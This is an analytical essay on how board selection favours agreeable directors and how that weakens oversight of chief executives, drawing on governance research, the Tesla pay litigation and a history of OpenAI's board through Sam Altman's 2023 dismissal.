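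In a second study, *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)* (2007), Westphal and Stern surveyed 760 outside directors at 300 companies and followed them for two years. Of these, 169 joined another board where a fellow director was chief executive or served on the nominating committee. Women in Management Review's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* (2007) summarises the results. Complimenting such a colleague a couple more times in a year, doing them one more favour and disagreeing with them one time fewer together raised a director's chance of a seat by more than 70%. Giving management advice seven times a year instead of twice raised it by about 30%. Directors who did more to monitor or control management were less likely to get a seat.

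In this system's defence, boards also rewarded directors who gave useful advice, so they weren't choosing on charm alone. But a director who also monitored would have lost some of that benefit. Women and members of ethnic minorities gained less than white men from advice and ingratiation, and lost more by monitoring. For first appointments, however, ingratiation helped those groups more.

Neither study covered nonprofits. Westphal speculated to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) that ingratiation would work in nonprofits too, since people everywhere like to be liked and feel bound to return favours.

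Even a careful nominating committee may find it hard to see through flattery. According to the University of Michigan's description of a later study by Westphal, people who won board seats were more likely to have built up their own liking and admiration for a high-status colleague before meeting them. The colleagues found them likeable and did not seem to notice any insincerity, perhaps because by then the admiration was largely sincere.

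Researchers rarely know what a future director thought of a company before joining its board. In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy could find out, because they studied financial analysts who had published recommendations on a company's shares before becoming independent directors of that company. Of these analysts' recommendations, 82.0% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% of other analysts' recommendations. These analysts also had relatively poor records, so it is hard to argue that the companies simply chose the best judges of their business.

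Few directors are former analysts, and someone who is optimistic about a company may still be willing to object. A director who believes in the company's plans might be the first to notice when the chief executive abandons them. Still, these analysts met the regulatory definition of independence even though they had publicly praised the company.

### A director's reputation with other boards

Companies differ in whether they want compliant directors, so not every director hoping for more seats has a reason to avoid monitoring. Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Director Reputation, CEO-Board Power, and the Dynamics of Board Interlocks*, tracked directors at 491 of the largest American companies over seven years. They used five signs to divide boards into active and passive ones, including the proportion of outside directors, how the company paid its chief executive, and whether the chief executive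 also chaired the board.

Directors who had helped strengthen a board tended to lose seats on passive boards and gain them on active ones, while those who had helped weaken a board tended to do the opposite. For example, when a director's board had separated the jobs of chief executive and chair, the study's coefficients imply about a third fewer new seats on passive boards and about 44% more on active ones. In this account, directors who monitor can have good careers, but at companies that already want monitoring, and the companies that most need them are the least likely to invite them.

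Levit and Malenko (2014; final version 2016) explain in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* how such a division could sustain itself. Their model has two companies. Each director privately leans towards shareholders or management. The directors of each company vote on whether to move control from the chief executive to the shareholders, for example by giving the board a separate chair. Outsiders see the result but not the individual votes. If a seat later falls vacant at either company, whoever controls that company looks for a sympathetic director from the other one.

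A director's leaning is θ, with higher values for those who favour shareholders. The director values shareholder control at v(1, θ) and management control at v(0, θ), so the personal benefit of moving control to shareholders is

Δ(θ) = v(1, θ) − v(0, θ).

This benefit rises with θ and averages zero across directors. A director who doesn't want a second seat votes for the change if Δ(θ) is positive. A director who wants one also considers what the other company will infer from the result. If managers control that company, a director who only slightly favours the change may vote against it to avoid looking like a troublemaker. If shareholders control that company, a director who slightly opposes the change may vote for it.

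Each board's choice therefore pushes the other in the same direction. When directors care enough about further board seats, the same pair of companies can end up in either of two outcomes. Either both boards are strong and a reputation for monitoring helps a director, or both are weak and that reputation hurts. Two similar industries or countries could settle into different patterns and stay there.

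Reforms can then have opposite effects in different places. Since 2004, American listed companies have had to report within four business days when a director leaves over a disagreement. Where most boards want independent-minded directors, such a report can help the director who left, but elsewhere it discourages other companies from inviting them. Levit and Malenko also identify a problem with strong boards. Directors may strip a chief executive of control just to look tough, even when the chief executive knows the business better and should have been left to run it.

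Studies of directors' careers support both halves of the model. Levit and Malenko cite Coles and Hoi, and Fich and Shivdasani, who found that directors gained board seats after acting in shareholders' interests. They also cite Helland and Marshall, who found that directors lost seats after doing so. Lel and Miller (2015) compared countries and found that a shareholder-friendly reputation helped directors in those where companies were generally well governed and protected their investors.

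Two points limit how far this applies to AI companies. First, the model covers only directors who want something from other boards. A retired executive who intends this to be her last seat has less to lose, although in a small field a director may instead be risking a job, a grant or an investment. Second, shareholder-friendly directors aren't necessarily the right monitors for a company with a public mission. A director who built a reputation by pressing managers for higher returns might press an AI company to release a model sooner.

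### Refusals and vetoes

Candidates also choose which boards to join. Someone who dislikes conflict may decline a seat on a divided board, and someone who would cause conflict may think a quiet board is a waste of time and turn it down. A seat on a troubled board also takes more hours and puts a director's reputation at greater risk, with little or no extra pay, and candidates with many other offers can most easily refuse it.

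Refusals may not leave a board with more agreeable people, because the candidates who accept a contentious seat may be those who mind conflict least. There is little direct evidence, since companies rarely publish the names of people who turned them down. *Why do directors join poorly performing firms* provides the nearest evidence. It compared new independent directors who joined poorly performing companies with those who joined better ones on nine measures. Only one measure had a significant negative effect on the likelihood of joining a poor performer, and overall the two groups were not significantly different. But poor performance is not the same as conflict, since a company can perform badly with a peaceful board, or very well while its directors fight over its purpose.

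The need to satisfy every group that can block a candidate probably has a clearer effect. It favours people who have never taken a public position on a disputed question, because any position gives at least one group a reason to object. At an AI company, a researcher who has called for slower releases may alarm investors, and an executive who has called for faster ones may alarm the safety staff.

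When several people can each veto a candidate, they can together exclude most outspoken candidates even if each rejects only a minority of them. Suppose three people each approve two-thirds of outspoken candidates and 97% of inoffensive ones. If they object for unrelated reasons, only about 30% of the outspoken candidates would get past all three, compared with about 91% of the inoffensive ones. More outspoken candidates would get through if the three tended to object to the same people.

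There is a reasonable argument for choosing directors whom every group accepts. Such a director may be the only person every group will listen to in a crisis. A director whom half the board tried to block may also start with little influence.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much it would matter if selection favoured agreeable people. Suppose that half the candidates for a board are forceful and would have an 80% chance of voting to remove a failing chief executive. The other half are agreeable and would have a 30% chance. If the board chose at random, the average director would have a 55% chance of voting for removal.

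Now suppose that the selection process passes 30% of the forceful candidates and 90% of the agreeable ones. Out of 100 candidates of each kind, 30 forceful and 90 agreeable people get through. Forceful people now make up a quarter of the pool, and the average probability falls to

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425.

The effect on the whole board is larger. On a board of seven, removing the chief executive takes four votes. If each director independently votes for removal with probability p, the chance of exactly k votes is C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k directors out of seven. Adding the results for k from four to seven gives the chance of removal, which falls from about 0.61 when p is 0.55 to about 0.34 when p is 0.425.

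Real directors don't vote independently, because they read the same papers and talk before the meeting. If all seven always voted the same way, the board would act as often as a single director, and selection would reduce the chance of removal only from 0.55 to 0.425. Correlation between votes weakens the effect of selection, and it makes the more agreeable board more likely to act than if its members voted independently.

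That calculation assumes that being in a group doesn't change each director's own probability, but it can. Karnofsky describes a bystander effect on boards, where nobody is sure who should act and so nobody does. If most directors will object only after someone else has, the board needs at least one person willing to go first. In this example, fewer than 1% of seven-member boards would have no forceful director if members were chosen at random, compared with about 13% under the biased selection. Votes can also be correlated because directors rely on the same information. If the chief executive's papers hide the failure from everyone, all seven directors may vote to keep him, and replacing two agreeable directors with forceful ones would make little difference.

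Favouring agreeable people also has a benefit, which corresponds to the second half of Karnofsky's test. Suppose a misleading complaint turns some directors against a chief executive who is doing well, and each forceful director would vote for removal with probability 0.4 and each agreeable one with probability 0.1. If directors vote independently, the chance of a mistaken dismissal is about 7% when the board chose its members at random and about 2% when it favoured agreeable people.

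Which board is better depends on how many of the chief executives who face a vote are really failing. If keeping a failing chief executive did as much harm as dismissing a good one, the agreeable board would be better as long as fewer than about one in six were failing. That threshold would be much lower for someone who thinks a bad chief executive at an AI company could do lasting harm to the public, and higher for someone who thinks a sudden dismissal could destroy the company.

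### What a friendly board may learn

The example also assumes that both boards know equally well how the chief executive is doing. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) challenges that assumption. In its model, the chief executive knows things about the company that the directors don't. The directors can use this information to give better advice, but also to overrule decisions the chief executive wants to keep. A chief executive who expects the board to interfere therefore has a reason to withhold it.

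A stricter board may both advise and monitor badly because it has poor information. Shareholders can gain by choosing a friendlier board that the chief executive will confide in. Levit and Malenko use the same idea to explain why a director who cares only about shareholders might still prefer to leave control with management.

To illustrate with different invented numbers, suppose the agreeable board in the worked example learns of the chief executive's failure nine times out of ten, because he talks to it freely, while the randomly chosen board learns of it half the time. The chance of removal is then 0.9 × 0.34 for the agreeable board and 0.5 × 0.61 for the randomly chosen one. Both come to about 0.3, so the two boards are about equally likely to remove him, even though the randomly chosen board is more willing to act.

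Whether a real chief executive would be this open depends on what there is to tell. A chief executive who is unsure about a new product has good reason to discuss it with sympathetic directors, since their advice might help and admitting the doubt would do little harm, but one who has misled the board about a safety test has little reason to tell even the friendliest directors. The argument for friendly boards is therefore stronger for difficult business decisions than for misconduct or incompetence. It is also weaker where directors can learn from auditors or staff, because the chief executive then controls less of what the directors know.

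### Disagreement and deadlock

Forceful directors can also block one another. In *Deadlock on the Board* (2020), Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino show how a board could keep a policy, or a chief executive, that every director thinks is the worst option. Suppose two directors both want to replace the chief executive, one with a scientist and the other with a sales executive. The first director would prefer the sales executive to the present chief executive, but fears that the second would then never agree to another change. So the first director votes against the sales executive and waits for a chance to hire the scientist. The second votes against the scientist for the same reason, and the chief executive stays.

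In this model, a board with more varied preferences can be worse at removing a chief executive. Shareholders may do better to appoint a director with a known bias if that director's vote lets the board reach a decision. The chief executive, by contrast, might welcome directors who disagree with one another, or even some who are biased against him, because they're less likely to agree on a successor and so can protect him as well as a silent board does.

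This is a serious objection to choosing directors simply for their willingness to disagree. It applies most to boards whose members want different things for the organisation. If directors share a goal and differ only about the facts, arguing can help them find out who is right. OpenAI and Anthropic have mixed purposes, so their directors are likely to disagree about both goals and facts.

A board at risk of deadlock has good reason to want a bridge-builder, someone whom both sides trust. But an agreeable director and a bridge-builder can look very similar in an interview. Both are courteous and have friends in every group, and former colleagues will praise both for bringing people together.

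Suppose three directors want to dismiss the chief executive, three want to keep him, and the seventh gets on well with everyone. A bridge-builder would speak to both sides, find out what evidence would change their minds and set a date for a decision. She would then vote, even though three colleagues might be angry with her and the chief executive might never speak to her again. A director who avoids conflict might begin the same way but then keep asking for more reviews. Each request would sound responsible, and the chief executive would keep his job because the board never voted.

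## How directors with ties to the chief executive behave

If selection favours agreeable people, the resulting boards should treat their chief executives more gently. Economists have tested this with the records of large listed companies, which must publish their directors' names and their top executives' pay. They compare boards with many ties to the chief executive to boards with few, looking at whom the boards dismissed, how much they paid executives and which acquisitions they approved.

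### Directors who joined after the chief executive

A director who joined after the chief executive took office may partly owe the seat to him. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of these "co-opted" directors at American companies in the S&P 1500, a broad stock index, from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of the directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted. About half of the independent directors, who were supposed to judge the chief executive, had joined after he took office.

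The researchers then estimated how much a poor share return raised the odds that the chief executive would lose the job. Let c be the co-opted share of the board, from 0 to 1, and r the company's share return over a year minus the market's. In their main equation, the return changes the logarithm of the odds of dismissal by

(−2.153 + 2.021c) × r.

Suppose a company's shares trail the market by 50 percentage points. If none of its directors are co-opted, meaning appointed after the chief executive took office, the odds that the chief executive is dismissed are almost three times what they would be if the shares had matched the market. The odds are about 80% higher on a board with the average level of co-option, and only about 7% higher on a fully co-opted board. The proportion of independent directors made no significant difference to this relationship. However, dismissals followed performance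 more closely and chief executives' pay was lower where independent directors who had joined before the chief executive held more of the seats.

Companies seldom admit to dismissing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. That count includes people who left for a better job and excludes anyone the board forced out at 62. In the same equation, chief executives with more co-opted boards were more likely to leave at any given return, possibly because co-option increases over a chief executive's time in office and departures come at the end of it. The finding is therefore about how much dismissals depended on performance, and it doesn't show that co-opted boards dismissed fewer people.

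When the co-opted share of the board rose from 47% to 79%, the chief executive also earned about 7% more, or roughly $345,000 a year, and the extra pay was no more closely tied to results. Capital spending rose slightly too, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with its own past.

The chief executive's success could explain some of this. Chief executives who do well stay longer, appoint more directors and, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts, can bargain for friendlier ones. Coles and colleagues tried to rule this out by using a rule change, proposed by the stock exchanges in 2002, that required every listed company to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new directors, which raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's record. The results mostly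 held. But the reforms of that period also changed audit committees, board meetings and the certification of accounts, and their effects are hard to separate completely.

The measure is less useful at companies whose founders still run them, such as Meta, because nearly every director there counts as co-opted. Even a director whom investors had forced on the founder would count.

### Shared schools, employers and clubs

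In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) studied social links between directors and chief executives, such as a shared university, home region or military service. Their sample was the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, from 1996 to 2005. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when Hwang and Kim also required directors to be socially independent of the chief executive. Boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less, and their decisions on pay and dismissal followed performance more closely. The number of socially linked directors also rose during a chief executive's tenure, which is consistent with chief executives helping to choose them.

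However, two people can come from the same region without having met. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, used links that made a meeting more likely. They counted a director as connected to the chief executive if the two had worked or served on a board together elsewhere, attended the same school at the same time, or been active in the same club or charity. Their data covered 2,083 companies and 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint connected directors.

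To find out whether ties to the chief executive did harm, Fracassi and Tate studied what happened when independent directors died or reached retirement age, because these departures seldom have much to do with a company's recent results. Of the 967 departures, 151 ended such a tie. The company's market value relative to its assets rose about 7% more after those departures than after the others.

This evidence is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Only 17 of the 151 connected directors died, and the rest retired, which gives a board time to plan, so part of the rise may reflect who replaced them. The rise appeared mainly at companies where shareholders had few rights, although the gap between those companies and the others was not statistically significant.

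Fracassi and Tate also found that companies whose directors had more ties to the chief executive made more and worse acquisitions. Their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. Major acquisitions need the board's approval, so this is closer to direct evidence of weak monitoring than a change in share price.

High pay is harder to interpret, because a chief executive's wide network can be valuable to a company. A study of 22,074 directors by Larcker, Richardson and colleagues, described by Knowledge at Wharton, linked chief executives' pay to their connections with directors, including connections through other people. In *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2009) found that each additional connection to an executive or director outside the company was associated with about $17,000 more in pay. This premium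 was unrelated to several measures of how well the company was governed, so they concluded that companies were paying for something useful. A well-connected chief executive probably also knows more of the company's own directors, so pay that looks like a favour from friends on the board could be payment for a useful network.

Ties among directors may have the opposite effect. Research summarised in the University of South Carolina's *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay* found that the chief executive's pay was more in line with shareholders' returns where independent directors had a longer and stronger history with one another. Directors who trust each other may find it easier to question the chief executive together. Directors who don't know each other could be independent of the chief executive and still be poor at acting as a group.

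### When friendly boards help

Breno Schmidt's *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015) found that companies whose directors had social ties to the chief executive saw better share returns on announcing an acquisition when advice was likely to be valuable, but worse returns when the need for monitoring was greater. This fits Adams and Ferreira's argument that chief executives share more information with friendly boards. It could also be consistent with Fracassi and Tate's results, since an average loss across companies can include gains at some of them. However, Schmidt had to infer each company's needs from its characteristics, and returns around an announcement measure only what investors expect of a deal.

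Co-opted boards may also encourage companies to take risks that pay off. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that companies with more co-opted boards were more innovative, as measured by patents and citations, and that co-opted independent directors accounted for most of the effect. Companies with more of these directors also tied chief executives' pay and dismissal less closely to performance, much as Coles and colleagues had found. The paper interprets this differently, however, because chief executives may be more willing to try something difficult if they won't lose their jobs when a project fails.

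Dismissing a chief executive is not always a success for oversight. Fisman and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, argue that boards can make mistakes when shareholders heavily influence the decision. They cite Jenter and Kanaan, who concluded that boards blame chief executives for results the executives could not control. When a co-opted board keeps its chief executive after a bad year, it may be protecting a friend, or it may have correctly judged that a recession caused the poor results.

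These findings are hard to apply to AI safety, because patents, acquisition returns and dismissals after a fall in the share price all concern what a company does for its owners. An AI company's board could approve excellent acquisitions and still fail to ask whether a new model was safe to release. If friendly directors make a chief executive bolder, that could help the company's research but also make it less cautious. Still, the studies show that directors who meet the legal test of independence can behave differently depending on their ties, and there is no obvious reason why safety decisions would be an exception.

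Nonprofits are even harder to compare. The standard tests of a lenient board do not work well for them, because they have no share price against which to judge a dismissal and many pay their chief executives modestly.

### How directors vote

Board minutes are usually secret, so most researchers infer what boards do from public events. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses detailed minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover a year at each company, with a total of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

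The boards fully or partly disagreed with the chief executive in only 2.5% of decisions, and they had more than one option to choose from about 1% of the time. But they asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive.

A vote to approve a budget can hide the directors' objections to it. At two companies, the board thought that the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board insisted on a new budget with large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he saw the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget he wanted.

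Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also describe a chief executive who was good at launching projects but poor at running the company from day to day. As the figures worsened, he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found a good position elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him. Researchers working from press reports would have recorded a voluntary departure. If friendly boards prefer quiet exits like this one, studies that rely on public dismissals may exaggerate how lenient those boards are.

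Government ministers had appointed these directors, and the chief executives could not sit on the boards, so a low number of votes against management does not prove that a chief executive has filled a board with friends. Directors may object before the vote, or the chief executive may drop a proposal that seems likely to fail. The directors earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and had no personal financial stake in the companies' value. In that respect they were more like nonprofit directors than directors of most listed companies. But the sample is small, and minutes do not record what directors and the chief executive say to each other between meetings.

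China has a much larger record of objections. Since 2004, listed companies there have had to disclose how independent directors vote. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) found 859 proposals up to 2012 that at least one independent director had voted against or abstained on. Dissent occurred at roughly 0.6% of board meetings, and in more than two-thirds of these cases only one director dissented. Investments, mergers and restructuring were the most common subjects, followed by dealings with people or companies connected to the business.

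The researchers compared directors who had voted differently on the same proposal. This removes many of the usual problems, because the directors faced the same chief executive, company and question. Directors in their first term were less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second. Chinese companies could keep an independent director for only two terms, so only first-term directors still needed management's goodwill to be reappointed. Younger directors and those with stronger public reputations dissented more, perhaps because they cared more about how other companies saw them.

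Dissent rarely stopped a proposal, but outsiders took it as a sign that something might be wrong. Share prices fell by an average of 2.6% around the news, and banks became less willing to lend. According to Jiang and colleagues, a director who loses the vote can still be useful if other people learn of the dissent. An outvoted director at a private AI company can't alert outsiders this way, because votes there are secret.

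The comparison works only for proposals that divided a board, so it reveals little about boards that never argued. Chinese boards also differ from American ones. In the study, 37% of independent directors were professors or researchers. Only 14% were executives of other companies, compared with about half in the United States. Chinese directors may therefore depend less on the approval of other chief executives.

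### What happens to directors who object

Some directors may become agreeable only after they join a board. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied how the corporate elite treated directors who had helped give boards more control over management, such as by separating the jobs of chief executive and chair. They surveyed directors and chief executives at large American companies about what they called social distancing, in which colleagues might leave a director out of informal meetings, stop asking for his opinion, or talk in front of him about friends he didn't know.

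Directors who had taken part in such reforms reported more of this treatment, and those who had experienced it were less likely to support similar reforms later. Nobody had to threaten to remove them from the board. Even a director with a secure income and no wish for further appointments might dislike sitting in a room where conversation stops when she speaks. However, the study relied on people's reports of how others had treated them, and directors already unhappy with a board may have been quicker to notice slights.

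The effects of selection are harder to measure because a board can change how a director behaves after she is appointed. Suppose a company appoints a forceful director who challenges the chief executive twice in her first year. Her colleagues start settling matters at dinners they don't invite her to, and by her third year she has stopped objecting. An outsider might wrongly conclude that she was already agreeable when the company chose her. Replacing her with someone equally forceful would probably achieve little unless her colleagues changed their behaviour as well.

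Social pressure can also support oversight. Westphal and Zajac argue in *Defections from the Inner Circle* that chief executives who sit on other companies' boards usually protect their fellow chief executives. But those who have come under stronger control at their own company may start to promote it elsewhere, because they no longer feel they owe their peers deference.

The American corporate elite has become less close-knit since Westphal and Khanna's study. For most of the twentieth century, a small group of people sat on the boards of many large companies. Chu and Davis (2016) found that boards' preference for well-connected candidates weakened in the 2000s and that this "inner circle" disappeared. A director who offends one board may now be less likely to meet its members on another, but this is less reassuring in a small industry. Several of SpaceX's directors have also served on Tesla's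 board, and a director who fell out with Musk at one of his companies would be unlikely to get a board seat at another.

Studies disagree about whether objecting harms a director's career. Jiang and colleagues found that directors in China who dissented were less likely to keep their seats, but later gained more seats at other companies and ran less risk of regulatory penalties. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* also used Chinese data, but found that vigilant directors tended to lose more directorships, possibly because companies preferred lax ones, even though investors seemed to value vigilance. Zajac and Westphal's American research might help explain the difference, since it found that active boards rewarded monitoring and passive boards punished it. The overall effect on a director's career would then depend on how many boards of each kind had vacancies.

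Fear of punishment can also push directors to object. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a more recent study in *Management Science*, found that Chinese independent directors became more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalised someone in their board network for negligence, and that the effect was long-lasting. Directors in Delaware usually have little to fear from the law when they rely on management's reports in good faith, so they have less reason to risk their colleagues' displeasure.

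### The Tesla pay case

In *Tornetta v. Musk*, a Delaware court examined the relationship between Tesla's board and its chief executive, Elon Musk. The board had granted Musk share options in 2018 worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets, and a shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued. Musk and several directors testified at a five-day trial in 2022. In January 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery cancelled the grant.

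In Tornetta v. Musk, the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick found that Elon Musk had controlled the process that set his 2018 pay package at Tesla, although he held only about 22% of the company's votes. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, had known Musk for about fifteen years. Antonio Gracias, another committee member, had done business with Musk for more than twenty years and regularly went on holiday with his family. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, carried messages between Musk and the committee. Maron had been Musk's divorce lawyer, and he cried during pre-trial testimony while describing his admiration for Musk.

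The directors described the pay talks as cooperative. McCormick believed them and concluded that nobody had bargained on the shareholders' behalf. The committee had not made the usual comparison with pay at similar companies. She also found that Tesla had inaccurately told shareholders that key directors were independent, so the shareholders' vote to approve the grant did not protect it.

Directors who cooperate with a chief executive can defend the outcome of this case. Musk would have received nothing from the grant if Tesla had missed its targets, and the company's market value grew more than tenfold in the following years. Shareholders voted for the grant again in June 2024, knowing what the judge had found. But the judge also asked whether the directors had tried to get the same work for less, and the rise in Tesla's value doesn't show whether they did.

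On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the grant. The court held that cancelling it was the wrong remedy because Musk would go unpaid for six years of work, and awarded one dollar in damages instead. The justices disagreed about whether the defendants were liable and decided the appeal on the remedy. They neither endorsed nor overturned McCormick's findings about the directors' ties.

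The case provides far more detail than a statistical study about how friendship can affect a negotiation, but it involves only one unusual chief executive and a decision about pay. It seems to have done little harm to these directors' standing with Musk, since SpaceX later picked both Ehrenpreis and Gracias for its pay committee.

### Challenging directors' independence after 2025

Delaware's 2025 amendments did not apply to the Tesla lawsuit, which was already under way, but they would make a similar lawsuit much harder to win. A shareholder without a majority must now hold at least a third of the votes to count as controlling. Musk's stake in 2018 was well below that, so under the new rule a court could not treat him as a controlling shareholder, however much the directors deferred to him.

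A shareholder would then have to challenge the directors one by one and overcome the new presumption that they were disinterested. Regular family holidays might be enough to overcome it, especially together with two decades of business dealings, although the ties in *Ayers* were not. The courts have not yet decided how close the ties must be. Directors of private companies cannot rely on the presumption.

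The amendments also narrowed the documents that shareholders can usually inspect before they sue, mainly to formal records such as minutes, papers given to the board and the questionnaires in which directors report their own ties. Emails and text messages, where people are more likely to reveal a friendship, are generally excluded. Shareholders need detailed facts about a relationship to start a case, but may be unable to get them until a judge has let the case proceed.

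These changes reduce the number of speculative lawsuits, which cost companies money and may deter good candidates from serving. Fewer directors will also have to testify about their friendships. The court learned about Gracias's holidays and Maron's tears because the Tesla case went to trial.

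## OpenAI's board from its founding to the dismissal of Sam Altman

Much of the public evidence about OpenAI's board also comes from a trial. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. In spring 2026, former directors and executives told a jury in Oakland, California, how the board had worked and why it had dismissed Altman.

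OpenAI's board is hard to reconcile with the idea that boards fill up with agreeable people. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, at the height of his success. He returned within days, and three of the four lost their seats.

### The founders and the first funders

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with two directors, Musk and Altman, who were co-chairs. Its 2016 bylaws made the board self-perpetuating and, unlike Delaware's default rule, let a majority of the directors act by written consent without a meeting. Donors and, later, investors had no vote. Three directors out of five could therefore change the board's membership in an afternoon, but a tied vote would block any change.

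In 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company to raise money, and Musk wanted to control it. One plan would have let him appoint four of 12 directors, while Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, got one seat each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk testified that he had first sought four of seven seats and expected his control to shrink as OpenAI grew, PBS reported. The two accounts are consistent if the founders meant to fill five of the 12 seats later. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman doubted Musk would give up control, because in his experience the leaders of successful startups rarely did.

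When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced that he was avoiding possible conflicts of interest. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk had quit because the others stopped him from taking control, while Musk said he had wanted to concentrate on his other companies (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). Altman said Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI. These explanations may all be partly true. The other founders had refused to give Musk control, although he supplied most of their money.

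Open Philanthropy, another early funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017 and got a seat on the board, which Karnofsky took. The details come from an essay John Loeber posted the day after Altman's dismissal. He pieced together the board's history from OpenAI's tax filings and announcements, old copies of its website and directors' LinkedIn profiles. According to a comment under the essay, Open Philanthropy's right to the seat lasted only three years, but Karnofsky stayed until autumn 2021.

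### Who joined and who left

The table follows Loeber's timeline, with corrections from the trial.

| Director | Joined | Left | Background | Route to the seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | December 2015 | 17 November 2023 | Investor; OpenAI's chief executive from 2019 | Co-founder |
| Elon Musk | December 2015 | February 2018 | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | Co-founder and main early donor |
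| Chris Clark | By end of 2016 | By February 2018 | OpenAI's first chief operating officer | Executive |
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 | Autumn 2021 | Founder of Open Philanthropy | Joined with the $30 million grant |
| Greg Brockman | By end of 2017 | 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's president | Co-founder |
| Ilya Sutskever | By end of 2017 | November 2023 | OpenAI's chief scientist | Co-founder |
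| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 | January 2023 | Co-founder of LinkedIn | Early supporter and investor |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Stayed | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Joined after OpenAI said it would add a director |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 | November 2019 | Had worked at a venture capital firm | Not known |
| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 | November 2023 | Technology entrepreneur | Not known |
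| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020 | March 2023 | Executive at Musk's companies | Already an adviser to OpenAI |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 | July 2023 | Former congressman and CIA officer | Not known |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 | November 2023 | Researcher at a Georgetown University think tank | Probably through Karnofsky |

Some of the dates are uncertain because OpenAI's documents conflict. A company blog post in March 2019 named Zilis as a director but not Yoon, while the tax filing for that year listed Yoon but not Zilis. Zilis first appeared in the 2020 filing. The 2016 filing also lists a secretary and treasurer, Jonathan Levy, who may not have been a director. Loeber could not find out when McCauley joined, but McCauley testified that it was in November 2018 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), which matches the filing for that year. Loeber also wrote that OpenAI had "removed" Musk, but at the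 trial both sides said he quit.

Most of the directors whose route to the board is known had founded OpenAI, worked for it, advised it or given it money. Most boards recruit through existing contacts in this way, but not all of these contacts came through Altman. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board at about the time Karnofsky resigned because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky chose Toner as his successor. A comment under Loeber's essay objects that Karnofsky could at most have proposed her. The bylaws support this objection, because they required the other directors to elect her.

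A director can be independent of the chief executive because she is close to someone else. Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021, while she was on the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). For a time she kept this from the other directors, so they could not take it into account. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to messages that appeared to show her keeping Musk informed about the company after he had left, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

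### Three departures in 2023

Between January and July 2023 the board shrank from nine directors to six. Hoffman left first, citing possible conflicts with his investments. He had co-founded Inflection, a rival AI company, the year before. In messages from October 2022, Sutskever said he felt betrayed, while Altman thought Hoffman had been careless but was generally a good board member. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* includes these messages, which were among thousands of pages of evidence the court unsealed in early 2026. The comment under Loeber's essay cites a report by the news site Semafor that Altman forced Hoffman out. Hoffman did have a serious conflict of interest, so a chief executive could have had good reason to want him gone.

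Zilis resigned in March without giving a public reason. According to the same comment, Semafor linked her departure to Musk's growing criticism of OpenAI. Hurd left in July to run for president and dropped out of the race three months later.

The board didn't replace any of the three directors who left. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed. The votes alone don't quite support this, because the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman would still have been a majority of seven, though not of eight. But even one more director might have argued for a slower process or warned Altman.

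### The argument over new directors

The remaining directors spent months discussing whom to add, and considered four people who worked on the risks of advanced AI: Ajeya Cotra, Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. Heath does not report who proposed or opposed any of them. In a sworn pretrial deposition, Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet. She said he had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding an expert on AI safety, and had generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups.

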